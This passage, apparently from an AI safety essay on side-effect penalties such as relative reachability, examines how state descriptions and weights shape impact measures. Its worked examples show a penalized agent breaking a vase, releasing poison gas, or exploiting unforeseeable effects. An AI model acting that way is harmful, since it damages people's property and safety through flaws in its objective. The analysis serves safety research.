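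Economists and philosophers have for decades debated a similar count as a way to compare the freedom of people who have different sets of options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for such a ranking and proved that ranking by the number of options, a principle they called "naive", is the only one that satisfies all three.

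Write A ≽ B if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if the two offer the same. The axioms are:

- No choice: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with only one option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is.
- Expansion: {x, y} ≻ {x} if x and y are different. Having two options is better than having one.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change their order.

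The ranking must also be transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.

Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, give a proof in two parts. The first shows that sets of equal size tie:

1. Sets with one option tie by the no-choice axiom.
2. Suppose all sets with n options tie, and let A and B have n + 1 options each.
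3. If A and B share an option, remove it from both. The remaining sets have n options and therefore tie. By independence, they still tie when the shared option returns.
4. If A and B share nothing, take B and replace one of its options with one from A. The new set shares an option with A and at least one with B, so it ties with both. By transitivity, A and B tie.

The second part shows that a larger set always ranks above a smaller one. Suppose A has more options than B, and let F be a subset of A that is the same size as B, so F ties with B. We can build A from F by adding the remaining options one at a time. By the expansion axiom, adding a new option g to a single-option set {f} makes it better, and by independence this is still true when both sets also contain the rest of F. Each added option therefore raises the ranking, so A ranks above B.

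In the reachability setting, the options are the states the agent can still reach. Let B be the set of states reachable from the baseline and A the set reachable from the current state. With equal weights, undiscounted reachability and a deterministic world, the penalty is the number of states in B but not in A, divided by |S|. If the agent has only lost options, A lies inside B and the penalty is

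(|B| − |A|) / |S|

For a given baseline, the outcome with the most reachable states has the lowest penalty, which matches the ranking Pattanaik and Xu derived. The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a similar index of freedom, the fraction of actions on a list that a person is free to take. When every state is reachable from the baseline, the penalty is 1 minus Steiner's index, computed over states instead of actions.

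The two rankings can differ if the agent has also gained options. Suppose it loses access to two states and gains access to three that were unreachable from the baseline. It now has more options, but the penalty is still 2/|S| because the cut-off at zero prevents gains from offsetting losses. The rankings can also differ under discounting, since two sets of the same size receive different penalties if the states in one are further away.

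Anyone who wants positive but unequal weights has to reject the theorem's no-choice axiom but can keep the other two. A ranking by the sum of such weights satisfies the expansion axiom, because adding y to {x} increases the sum. It also satisfies independence, because adding an option to two sets raises both sums by the same amount. It violates only the no-choice axiom, since {x} ranks above {y} if x has the larger weight.

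Barberà and colleagues describe a later theorem by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy about ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer. The theorem assumes that a set offers more freedom than any smaller set it contains, and that merely redistributing options among people cannot increase everyone's freedom. Under these conditions, each option can be given a weight so that the set with the larger total offers more freedom, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

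### Options nobody would choose

The expansion axiom and the independence axiom together imply that every extra option increases freedom. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that some options are worthless. Potoms and Lauwers (2012), in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, illustrate this with a person who has twelve equally good options and then receives a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. They quote Pattanaik and Xu, who later conceded that even libertarians who value freedom for its own sake would agree that such an option "normally" adds nothing to freedom. Potoms and Lauwers suggest ranking sets by their best option and breaking ties by counting only the options tied for best.

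Sen gives the milder example of a second car that is much like the one already on offer but has a defective gearbox. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, grants that one might say a clearly worse option increases the amount of freedom in some trivial sense, but denies that it increases the value of that freedom. A side-effect penalty is meant to discourage losses that people would regret, so a count could measure the amount of freedom perfectly well and still give the agent a poor reason to protect the thirteenth option.

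One reply is that a seemingly useless state may turn out to be needed. People value options partly because they do not know what they will want later, and the case for weighting states by the chances of later tasks relies on the same idea. This reply justifies keeping the car with the defective gearbox, which someone might want for parts, but it is much less convincing for the beheading.

In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu call an option essential to a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. To compare two sets, they find the essential options in their union and rank higher the set that contains more of them. Plain counting is the special case in which every option is essential in every set. An option might be essential because a reasonable person could prefer it to all the others in the set. On that reading, weighting states equally means treating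 each one as a state that somebody might reasonably want most.

### Near-duplicates

Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare someone with ten ways to walk to work to someone with one way to walk and one way to cycle. The first has five times as many options, but the second arguably has more freedom because the options are more varied. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, had already proposed ranking sets by the range of their options rather than the number.

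Examples like this conflict with the independence axiom. Suppose the sets {first walking route} and {cycling} offer the same freedom. Under the axiom, they should still offer the same freedom after we add a second walking route to both. But the second route adds variety to the cycling set and almost none to the set that already has a walking route.

Unequal weights cannot solve the problem on their own. A designer could give each of the ten walking routes a tenth of the weight of cycling, so that together they count as much as cycling. The penalty for losing nine of the routes would then be 0.9 times the penalty for losing cycling, even though the person could still walk to work. A sum of fixed weights adds the same amount for each loss, whatever else remains available.

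One variant of the reachability penalty deals with this differently, by giving partial credit for reaching a similar state. While one walking route remains, each of the others still gets nearly full credit, so losing nine adds very little to the penalty. But with equal weights, losing all ten would still add about ten times as much as losing the bicycle, so the designer would also have to reduce the weights of near-duplicates.

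Fayard and colleagues also point out that some sets of options are infinite, so counting cannot distinguish between them. For example, a robot that can stand anywhere in a room has infinitely many positions available. Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Xu extended their approach to infinite sets, where one possibility is to rank sets by volume. Volume depends on the scales used to describe the options, so a designer who uses volume instead of a count still has to justify the choice of scales.

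### Options of unequal value

Sen's objection to the no-choice axiom applies most directly to equal weights. He imagined being allowed to go home from the office only by hopping on one leg, or only by walking. The axiom implies that he is equally free in both cases, which Sen thought absurd because he would much rather walk.

Defenders of the axiom can answer that Sen is better off walking but no freer. Gustafsson accepts this answer, reasoning that being forced into a good outcome may be better than being forced into a bad one, but neither offers any freedom of choice, so freedom cannot explain the difference. A theory of freedom can leave the quality of outcomes to another part of ethics. But an agent's reward covers only the current task, so if the side-effect penalty ignores the quality of the states that remain reachable, nothing else in the agent's objective accounts for it.

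It might seem possible to keep the no-choice axiom and simply stop counting options that nobody would want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden showed that this leads to a contradiction. Barberà and colleagues present their proof, in which every reasonable person prefers x to y:

1. Adding x to {y} gives people something better, so {x, y} ≻ {y}.
2. By the no-choice axiom, {y} ~ {x}.
3. Adding y to {x} gives them nothing they would want, so {x} ~ {x, y}.

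The last two steps together imply that {y} and {x, y} offer the same freedom, which contradicts the first. Someone who wants to ignore worthless options and give credit for better ones therefore has to accept that some single options offer more freedom than others. Weights make this simple by giving good states more weight than worthless ones, which get zero.

Gustafsson draws a more radical conclusion from a related argument, which uses weaker conditions that still conflict. In a version of his example, reasonable people may differ over whether to buy insurance or go without, but all of them would prefer free insurance to either. The choice between buying and going without offers more valuable freedom than being forced to buy, and adding free insurance to that choice cannot make the freedom less valuable. Once free insurance is available, however, the other two options add nothing, so being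 given free insurance with no alternative must offer freedom at least as valuable as the original choice. It would then offer more valuable freedom than being forced to buy, although neither situation involves any choice.

Gustafsson infers that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to, not for its own sake. If he is right, a designer cannot defend equal weights by claiming that each option has some value in itself. The designer has to argue from what people might later do with the options, and therefore from ignorance about which ones they will need.

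### Quantity as one part of the measure

The philosopher Ian Carter has defended a purely quantitative component in measuring freedom. He argues that freedom has value independent of the value of the particular things a person is free to do, partly because people cannot foresee which options they will come to value. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) note in *Freedom Counts* that the economist James Foster has likewise suggested that counting may be natural when nothing is known about a person's preferences. This is close to the argument for equal weights in a side-effect penalty.

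Sugden objects that options matter only if the choice between them is significant. Choosing between a good apple and a rotten one takes no thought, so the rotten apple contributes nothing. He therefore considers the preferences that reasonable people might have in the person's position, and gives no credit for an option that none of them would choose. This requires less information than Sen's approach, which depends on the person's own preferences, but somebody still has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Barberà and colleagues observe that Jones and Sugden take the set of reasonable preferences as given.

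Sugden's approach would let a designer weight most states equally and give zero weight to those that no reasonable person could want. But whether an option is significant depends on what else is available. Hopping home is insignificant while walking is possible, but becomes important if it is the only way left to get home. If the designer had permanently given hopping zero weight, the agent could remove this last option without penalty. Equal weights avoid that mistake, which gives Carter's position some force in penalty design. A small positive weight protects states that look worthless only because better ones are available.

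### How people rank sets of options

Ferreira and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options. Participants read about two men who needed the same minor operation and whose insurance plans gave them access to different hospitals. Each hospital had separate ratings for staff and comfort. In 15 comparisons, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which insurance plan was better overall.

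The researchers matched each participant's answers to the closest of 23 rules. When asked about freedom, 68% of participants fitted rules based mainly on the number of options, including 38% who fitted plain counting. When asked which plan was better, only 16% fitted rules based mainly on the number of options, while 37% fitted rules based on the best hospital available.

In five of the comparisons, one plan offered two good and very similar hospitals, and the other offered those two plus a third. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each listed answer. The rest said the two plans were equally good or, on the question about freedom, named the smaller plan or said there was no difference.

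| Hospital added (staff rating, comfort rating) | Larger plan offers more freedom | Larger plan is better | Smaller plan is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and different (80%, 75%) | 75 | 60 | 10 |
| Good and nearly identical (70%, 90%) | 73 | 52 | 8 |
| Slightly worse (68%, 88%) | 67 | 41 | 15 |
| Poor (60%, 60%) | 64 | 36 | 19 |
| Very poor (20%, 30%) | 55 | 25 | 28 |

Most participants thought that even a very poor hospital increased freedom, contrary to Sen's view of worthless options. They also discounted near-duplicates less than the theorists did, since almost as many thought that a nearly identical hospital increased freedom as thought that a different one did. But only a quarter thought the plan with the very poor hospital was better, and slightly more preferred the plan without it.

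Another comparison tested the no-choice axiom. One plan offered a single hospital rated 80% on both measures, and the other a single hospital rated 60% on both. Only 55% of participants said the two men had the same freedom, and 87% said the plan with the higher-rated hospital was better. When one plan offered three mediocre hospitals and the other a single excellent one, 69% said the first offered more freedom, but 73% thought the second was better.

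The question of which plan is better is more relevant to a side-effect penalty, because designers want to know how bad a loss is, not just how much freedom it removes. The answers are evidence against equal weights, but they do not support ignoring the number of options altogether. When participants thought one plan offered more freedom but no better hospital, they still judged that plan better overall in 48% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that people value freedom for its own sake. Of the participants who had at least one such case, 85% gave this answer at least once.

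The survey covered plans with at most three hospitals, all of which a patient could decline, so it provides little evidence about sets of thousands of states or about options that could do harm just by being available. Some laboratory experiments suggest that extra options can make people worse off. Ferreira and colleagues cite one in which more than a quarter of participants preferred to remove tempting options from their own menus, and another in which people valued a menu less than the best item on it, possibly because they feared choosing badly.

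## States that differ in ways nobody cares about

The hospital survey could count options because everyone agreed on what a single hospital was. There is no such agreement about what counts as a single state of the world. A state representation, which a designer chooses or the agent learns, determines which situations count as different states. When every state counts equally, the representation therefore also determines how much weight each situation gets.

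### One room, four descriptions

In the room with the vase and the canister of poisonous gas, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5 because it makes three of the six states unreachable. Suppose the software also records which of nine directions the intact vase is facing, and the agent can turn the vase as it likes. The vase then has ten conditions, nine intact and one broken, which combine with the canister's three to make 30 states. Breaking the vase makes 27 of them unreachable, so the penalty rises to 0.9, although nothing in the room is different.

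Recording more detail can also lower the penalty. Suppose the software records one intact condition and nine arrangements of the broken pieces, and the agent can sweep the pieces from one arrangement into another. Breaking the vase then makes only 3 of the 30 states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.1.

Now suppose the software ignores these details and records ten patterns of dust on the floor. The agent can turn the original pattern into any of the other nine, but the dust then never changes again. Disturbing the dust therefore makes 54 of the 60 states unreachable.

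| What the description adds | States | Break the vase | Disturb the dust | Destroy the canister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Nine directions of the intact vase | 30 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Nine arrangements of the pieces | 30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Ten patterns of dust | 60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

With the last description, an agent forced to either disturb the dust or break the vase would break the vase for any value of β. This result assumes that the dust can't be rearranged after the first disturbance. If the agent could keep rearranging it among the nine disturbed patterns, it would lose access only to the original pattern, and the penalty for disturbing the dust would be 0.1.

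Splitting a state has a simple effect when the agent can move freely between the finer versions. Suppose a designer splits each state s on a coarse list into n_s versions, making N states in total. With undiscounted reachability, the agent gains or loses access to all the versions of s together, so equal weights on the finer list give

d(c; b) = Σ_s (n_s/N) · max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

This is the weighted penalty on the coarse list with w_s = n_s/N. In the description with nine directions, each original state with an intact vase has weight 9/30 = 0.3, and each with a broken vase has weight 1/30. In an earlier example, a designer chose the same weights after forecasting that later tasks would probably need the vase, but here they come from a decision about how to record the vase's position.

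A designer can reproduce any set of positive rational weights by splitting states in the right proportions. The argument from ignorance doesn't help to choose between representations, because a designer who has no idea what people will need also has no idea whether they will need the vase to face a particular way.

Irrelevant detail can also weaken the protection of things that matter. Suppose the agent cannot cross the room without disturbing the dust, and its first step leaves only six of the 60 states reachable, three of them with an intact vase. Breaking the vase then adds 0.05 to the penalty per step instead of 0.5. In the earlier example, the direct route left the agent in the room for four steps after it broke the vase, so breaking it now adds 0.2β in total. The detour keeps the agent in the room for two more steps at 0.9β each, which adds 1.8β, and it loses the agent 2 points of task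 reward. The agent therefore breaks the vase at every value of β.

The problem arises partly because relative reachability applies the penalty at every step. If it penalized each permanent loss only once, a high enough β would make the agent walk around the vase, but β would have to be ten times as high as in a room described without the dust.

### Dilution

Suppose a description has 1,000 states, and people care about only the 10 in which an antique clock works. In the other 990 the clock is in pieces, and the agent can rearrange the pieces but not put the clock back together. Taking the clock apart makes all 10 valuable states unreachable, so with equal weights the penalty is 10/1,000 = 0.01. If every later task needs a working clock, the correct penalty is 1. The error is 0.99, the maximum the total variation bound allows for these two sets of weights.

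Extra detail doesn't always dilute the penalty in this way. Adding dust to the description left the initial penalty for breaking the vase at 0.5 because every pattern of dust can occur with an intact vase or a broken one, so the numbers of intact-vase and broken-vase states both grew tenfold. Dilution occurs when the description distinguishes more finely among worthless conditions than among valuable ones. Detailed physical descriptions tend to do this, since there are usually far more ways to arrange a machine's parts so that it doesn't work than so that it does.

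A designer could multiply β by 100 to make up for the dilution, but this would also multiply the penalty for losses nobody minds. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, and doing it unavoidably loses irrelevant states that add 0.5 to the penalty before it is multiplied by β. If each loss is penalized once, the agent won't do the task when β is above 20. When β is 20, dismantling the clock adds at most 0.2 points to the penalty, so the agent would dismantle it to avoid a single extra step that subtracts 1 point.

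Sampling makes a diluted penalty harder to learn. Ten goals drawn at random from the 1,000 states include no valuable ones about 90% of the time, which makes the estimated penalty for dismantling the clock zero. Most of the remaining samples include one valuable state and give an estimate of 0.1, which is ten times too high. The estimates average to the correct penalty, but the agent needs many samples to learn it.

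### Air, heat and poisonous gas

In an online discussion, Krakovna ranked irrelevant factors first among her concerns about impact measures. She expected that in the real world such measures, especially value-agnostic ones, would mostly reflect things people don't care about, such as heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. They would then fail to distinguish effects people consider large from those they consider small. A penalty strong enough to prevent the large effects would also discourage harmless actions, making the agent much less useful.

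If the state included an exact description of the air, relative reachability would hardly distinguish between actions. Any movement by the agent sends the molecules along different paths, and the agent could practically never return them to a configuration it could have reached by doing nothing. The penalty would be about the same for crossing the room carefully as for wrecking it. With a high β the agent would do nothing, and with a lower β it would act almost as if there were no penalty.

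Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the same failure for a penalty that counts how many things an action affects. Even the twitch of a thumb has a gravitational influence on every particle it can eventually reach, so every action receives the maximum penalty. According to the entry, this failure might not show up in training. An agent with a crude model of the world may behave well because it believes its actions affect only a few things. If it later learns more physics, it will find that everything it does affects everything else, and the penalty will no longer influence its choices. Equal weights carry a similar risk whenever the agent learns its own representation, because each new distinction it learns changes the weights even if the formula stays the same.

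Krakovna suggested that coarser perception might help. If the agent cannot see air molecules, rooms that differ only in the positions of those molecules look the same to it, as they do to people. But she pointed out that people also have trouble perceiving some things that matter to them, such as poisonous gas, so designers may not want to limit the agent to human senses.

Suppose the robot in the six-state room has no gas sensor, and a canister that has released its gas looks the same as a sealed one. After the gas escapes, the robot still represents the canister as sealed and every state as equally reachable as before, so its estimate of the penalty for releasing the gas is 0 instead of 0.67. A designer cannot solve the problem by discarding every detail below a certain size, because poisonous gas differs from clean air only in its molecules. The description has to leave out most facts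 about the air and keep those that affect people.

On AXRP, Krakovna said the state representation should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the human reward function, which represents how good each state is for people. Treating everything as one state would be too coarse for someone who prefers green vases to red ones, but ignoring the exact positions of a vase's molecules might be fine. This standard would remove the dust patterns and the nine directions of the vase, but a designer must know something about what people value to apply it. It also doesn't settle how much each remaining state should count, since green and red vases would stay separate whether people preferred one slightly or strongly.

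The variant of relative reachability that gives partial credit for similar states still requires someone to decide which differences matter, because someone has to choose the measure of similarity. A suitable measure could treat two arrangements of air molecules as almost identical, and a breathable room and a poisonous one as very different.

Another option is to count only effects the agent can foresee. The agent can't predict how its movements will change next year's weather, so those changes would not count toward the penalty. The Arbital entry raises the possibility that an agent could then release poison into the environment as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Krakovna also worried that an agent might deliberately cause effects of this kind if they were not penalized.

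### A bucket of water

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, turned the dependence on human preferences into a thought experiment. A robot has to reach a destination on the far side of a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands in front of the pool, and its water has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. The fastest route takes the robot straight through the pool, kicking the bucket into it on the way. Whether the robot can reverse this depends on what people care about in the water:

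- If they care about the rough quantity, it can dip the bucket into the pool and fill it again.
- If they care about the balance of salts, restoring the water is possible but takes a lot of difficult work.
- If they care about the exact molecules, nothing the robot does can bring the water back.

In Armstrong's examples, the bucket might contain ordinary water, water that someone has carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died.

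In terms of reachability, the three cases differ in how many steps the robot needs to return to a state that counts as the original one. Suppose refilling the bucket takes 5 steps and restoring the salts takes 200. The table shows how much less reachable the original state becomes in each case.

| What has to match | Steps to restore it | Loss, undiscounted | Loss, discounted with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
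| Quantity | 5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Salts | 200 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Molecules | Impossible | 1 | 1 |

The penalty for the same kick can therefore be almost zero or the maximum for that state, depending on which description the designer chooses. Recording every molecule doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty is then just as high when the bucket contains ordinary water.

Armstrong could not see how any measure of low impact could work without including some human preferences. Such a measure has to distinguish the cases where kicking the bucket is "forbidden, allowable, or mandatory", and he thought only preferences separate them. In the discussion below his post, Krakovna considered the details about reversibility and molecules a distraction. She thought the central objection was that a value-agnostic measure cannot distinguish water that is valuable to someone, for example because it has sentimental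 value, from water that is not. Armstrong called this an excellent summary.

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A value-agnostic measure uses only facts about the physical situation and how it could develop.
2. The bucket of ordinary water and the bucket of bath water can be physically alike in every respect that such a measure takes into account.
3. The measure therefore gives the same penalty for kicking either one, and with the same task and the same β, the robot treats them alike.
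4. People want the robot to kick one and spare the other, so it gets at least one case wrong.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. The widow's attachment is also a physical fact, recorded in her brain and perhaps on a label, so the two situations are never identical. But a measure that only counts reachable states treats her memories like any of the thousands of other details that distinguish one state from another. A measure that used her memories to work out what the water meant to her would be inferring human preferences, which Armstrong says is necessary.

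The conclusion is also weaker than it may seem, because a measure that sometimes makes mistakes can still be worth having. Suppose a robot loses 2 points for walking around a bucket and 1,000 for destroying precious water. If it cannot tell buckets apart, it should walk around all of them when more than one in 500 contains something precious, and it will do slightly worse than an informed robot in most cases. Its designer still has to know roughly how often people keep precious things in buckets and how much they would mind losing them. This is information about preferences, but much less than a full account of what people value.

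### Walking around the bucket anyway

Turner replied that the robot would walk around the bucket, and that not kicking it carried no real risk. Armstrong accepted this for the case he had described, but objected that in other cases the robot has to do something like kicking the bucket. Almost any action is a terrible and irreparable loss under some possible set of preferences, so a robot that refused to take such actions would never do anything. Armstrong later added this point to the original post.

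Armstrong's objection works against an absolute prohibition but is less convincing against a penalty. Krakovna pointed out that designers use a penalty so that the agent can accept a loss when the task is important enough. If there is a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer can set a low β and the robot will kick the bucket. Averaging over states also prevents any single state from ruling out an action, since losing one state in a thousand changes the average by only 0.001. The objection is convincing again when the description is so fine that nearly every action makes nearly every state unreachable, as with the air molecules.

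Armstrong agreed with Krakovna that β can represent how valuable the contents are compared with the task. But β cannot make the robot prefer a route past ordinary water to an equally short one past the bath water. Krakovna proposed fixing this by weighting the reachable states or the goals the agent must remain able to pursue. She added that this need not require asking people, because an agent might infer their preferences from how they have already arranged the world.

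Another participant relied on everyday clues of this kind. People seldom leave something precious unattended in a cheap-looking container where others will trip over it, and if they do, the loss is partly their own fault. This rule is sensible for a household robot, but it comes from knowing how people treat things they value.

Turner also argued that attainable utility preservation, which is based on goals instead of states, removes the need to think about molecules. He developed this position in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019).

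### The cost of replacing the contents

Michael Cohen, another participant, suggested that the difficulty of recreating the water might distinguish the cases without any information about preferences. He had in mind attainable utility preservation with many different utility functions, which are rules that assign a value to each outcome. He thought most of them would assign about the same value to a new bucket with the same salts as to the old one, even though the atoms were different. Kicking over the bucket would then reduce the value attainable under those functions by roughly the amount lost in replacing its contents. The agent would take more care with a mixture that was hard to replace, and less with one that was useful for few purposes. He said he was very unsure whether the method would work this way.

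If someone can replace a thing quickly and cheaply, losing it seldom does much harm, so the cost of replacement is a rough upper limit on the loss. But it is a poor estimate of the loss itself, because many irreplaceable things are worthless, such as the exact pattern of dust on a floor.

Krakovna and colleagues noted that discounted reachability counts the time needed to reach a state but ignores any reward the agent gives up on the way. If the robot could order a new batch of the industrial water in one step for an enormous price, discounted reachability would penalize the loss only slightly. They suggested adding a term for the reward given up.

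Armstrong's reply to Turner also applies to Cohen's suggestion. The robot may protect a bucket it could safely kick if some of the utility functions in the set depend on the exact molecules, and it may kick the bath water if none do. Cohen assumed that most utility functions would be indifferent to particular atoms. That is plausible for the aims people usually have, but Krakovna expected that randomly chosen utility functions would mainly reward particular configurations of air molecules. To get Cohen's result, someone has to choose a description or a set of goals that leaves out most of the atoms.

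### Descriptions that predict the future

Donald Hobson made a more ambitious proposal, which was to choose the description by how well it predicts what will happen. Suppose the water is going into a nuclear reactor that will explode if the salts are slightly wrong. The two buckets look alike now but lead to very different futures, and a measure could detect this without any information about what people value.

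Hobson wanted to use descriptions that continue to narrow down the future in a simple way. If someone shakes a box of sand, its total mass and average speed are good descriptions in this sense. A scrambled code computed from the position of one atom is a bad one, because after a moment it says almost nothing useful about where anything is. His test for reversibility works as follows:

1. The robot has one hour in which to act.
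2. It then has a second hour in which it could try to undo the effects.
3. The test compares all the good descriptions of the result with what they would have been if the robot had done nothing.
4. The action is reversible if something the robot could do in the second hour would bring them approximately back into line.

The robot doesn't have to undo anything. It is allowed to kick a bucket of ordinary water but not to tamper with the reactor's water, because radiation levels and the working of power stations appear in many good descriptions. Hobson called this a rough sketch and said he would not be surprised if some version of it worked or if none did.

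Armstrong answered that people's ideas of what is similar enough do not follow physical similarity. Someone who needs any liquid at all would accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, while for the widow any change to the bath water is irreversible. He asked whether Hobson was leaving human judgement to determine which effects were significant. Hobson said he was not, and proposed that an effect is more significant if it predictably changes what happens to a large amount of energy. Under this rule, a robot could shuffle an already well-shuffled pack of cards, but it could not move its elbow in just the right way to start a hurricane.

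The proposal deals well with the reactor and with air molecules whose exact positions soon stop mattering. It does less well with heat and convection currents, the other items on Krakovna's list. Temperature is an excellent predictor and involves a lot of energy, yet people rarely care if a robot's motor slightly warms the air in a room. Some serious losses, such as the accidental deletion of a professor's lecture notes, involve very little energy. The physical consequences of the kick also don't explain why the bath water was precious.

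In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, who studies how agents form concepts, gave an argument that could support a later version of the idea. Only a small summary of an object's details reaches distant parts of the world, because noise wipes out the rest. In a large world, most things are far from any given object, so most utility functions depend mainly on such summaries. An average over many utility functions should therefore depend on the summaries and not on the details that noise destroys.

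If Wentworth is right, a designer could remove many irrelevant distinctions without consulting anyone. That would help a lot, because microscopic details account for nearly all the states in an exact physical description. But the argument concerns what most utility functions have in common, and the widow's is unusual. Her bucket is different because of where the water came from, which a sample of the water would not reveal.

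### Can any useful measure be value-agnostic?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the general claim that no useful impact measure is value-agnostic. Commenting on Turner's 2018 list of requirements, he proposed adding that a measure should by itself rule out every scenario in which humanity becomes extinct, but still let AI systems do most of what people were already using them for. He doubted that any measure could do this while being agnostic about values, goals, representations and environments. His example was AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human players of the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, and a measure with no information about values cannot take that into account.

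In a later exchange with Turner, Shah restated the claim, saying he thought no measure could be objective (independent of human values), safe and useful all at once. A penalty that is always zero is objective and useful but not safe, because it lets the agent do anything. Shah gave an example of a penalty that is objective and safe but not useful. If doing nothing earns a reward of 0 and no plan can earn more than 1, a penalty of 2 for everything except inaction ensures that the agent never acts. He repeated the claim in his *Alignment Newsletter* in March 2019, saying he expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two properties.

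Shah said he had not proved this. Turner warned that it is often hard to tell what is impossible from what nobody yet knows how to do, and thought that confusing the two had held back earlier work on impact measures. Shah then restated his position as a demand that anyone proposing a value-agnostic measure explain why his argument does not apply to it. This more modest version is easier to defend, and the bucket of water is a good test case for it.

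Turner also responded to the example of Go, saying that people who lose to a program can still switch it off and go back to being the best players. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and that human goals are not the kind that a single defeat ruins forever. Another participant objected that people might want never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, a goal that one event could violate permanently. Turner doubted that people hold this goal in such an absolute form, and thought they more likely want as little suffering as possible.

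The bath water is a smaller example of a loss that nobody can repair later, whatever abilities they have. Turner could reasonably reply that an impact measure is meant to prevent catastrophes and can leave such cases to the rest of the agent's objective. But his defence relies on a general claim about human goals. If people mainly cared about events that can happen only once, preserving their later options would be a poor way to protect what they care about.

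Krakovna agreed with Shah. On AXRP, she credited him with the point that a measure probably could not be both value-agnostic and useful in the way people want. She mentioned the bucket as an example, although she wasn't sure how much she liked it. She did not think it was important for a measure to be value-agnostic, since designers could include human preferences through the representation, the weights or both. She thought a better test was whether designing the measure is easier than teaching an AI system human values in general. She was unsure whether it is, but thought a separate part of the reward function that deals only with impact might also be easier for people to interpret.

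Armstrong took almost the same position. He told Krakovna that they fully agreed if a measure could use some information about preferences but need less than it would take to learn human values in full. He expected it to need less because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. According to Arbital's entry, the question of which variables matter is complicated and depends on values, but "low impact" may still have a much simpler core than "avoid bad impacts".

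For the bucket, someone only has to tell the robot whether the quantity, the salts or the molecules matter. A house contains thousands of objects that raise similar questions, but many of the answers will be the same across households. For example, almost everyone cares whether the air is safe to breathe, and few people care about the molecules in their buckets.

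## Keeping catastrophic states reachable

A good description of the world leaves out air molecules and dust, but it has to include the states that people most want to avoid. In the example with the vase and the canister, the room is full of poisonous gas in two of the six states. With equal weights, these two states have a third of the total weight, so the agent incurs a penalty for making them unreachable.

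### Destroying the canister and releasing the gas

If the agent safely destroys the canister, it can reach only the two states with a destroyed canister. If it releases the gas, it can reach only the two states with gas in the room. With undiscounted reachability, each action makes four of the six states unreachable.

| Action | Sealed states lost | Released states lost | Destroyed states lost | Penalty |
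|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Destroy the canister | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Release the gas | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |

Half of the penalty for destroying the canister comes from losing the ability to fill the room with gas. Each term in the sum measures how much of its ability to bring about a state the agent has lost, regardless of whether that state is good or bad, so the penalty treats the ability to cause a disaster as an option worth keeping. If the weights are the probabilities of later tasks, equal weights imply a one-in-three chance that the next task will be to fill the room with gas.

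The ranking gets worse if the room contains a second vase. There are then twelve states. Breaking both vases loses nine of them, for a penalty of 0.75, while releasing the gas loses eight, for a penalty of 0.67. An agent that had to do one or the other would release the gas.

The canister is an illustration, but researchers have described the general problem. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty should reflect whether an effect is negative, neutral or positive, as well as how large it is. They imagine an agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its other work. A penalty on impact would discourage the agent from removing it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues start from a remark in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

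### When the task requires destruction

A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, which is how Krakovna and colleagues allow an agent to break eggs for an omelette. The same applies to an agent whose task is to destroy the canister. If the task is worth 10 points and the agent stays in the room for four time steps afterwards, the penalty is about 2.67β, so the agent destroys the canister if β is below 3.75. In the earlier example, the agent walked around the vase if β was above 1, so the designer has a reasonable range to choose from, between 1 and 3.75.

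This defence fails if the reward doesn't distinguish between destruction and release. Suppose the task is to empty the canister, and the agent loses 1 point per step. Letting the gas out takes one step, while neutralizing it takes two. The penalty is the same either way, so the agent lets the gas out at every value of β. The reward also doesn't help when the canister has nothing to do with the task. Even if the agent could safely destroy it in passing without losing time, it would still have a reason not to.

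### Disasters that happen by default

The inaction baseline also limits the problem. The agent still has a reason not to make the disaster impossible, but it has no reason to stop other people from doing so. Suppose a disposal crew is coming to destroy the canister at noon. If the agent does nothing, the gas-filled states will be unreachable after noon, so it gains nothing by hiding the canister from the crew.

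However, the agent also incurs no penalty if it happens to block the crew's way while doing its task, even though this keeps a disaster possible that would otherwise have become impossible. All six states then stay reachable, compared with two in the baseline, but the cut-off at zero means this increase doesn't affect the penalty.

The baseline also excuses disasters the agent did not cause, which Krakovna and colleagues do not count as side effects of its actions. Take the faulty valve again, which will release the gas unless the agent intervenes. Once the gas would have escaped, equal weights give these penalties:

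- If the agent does nothing, the penalty is 0 because the room is in its baseline state.
- If the agent has repaired the valve, the penalty is also 0 because all six states are still reachable.
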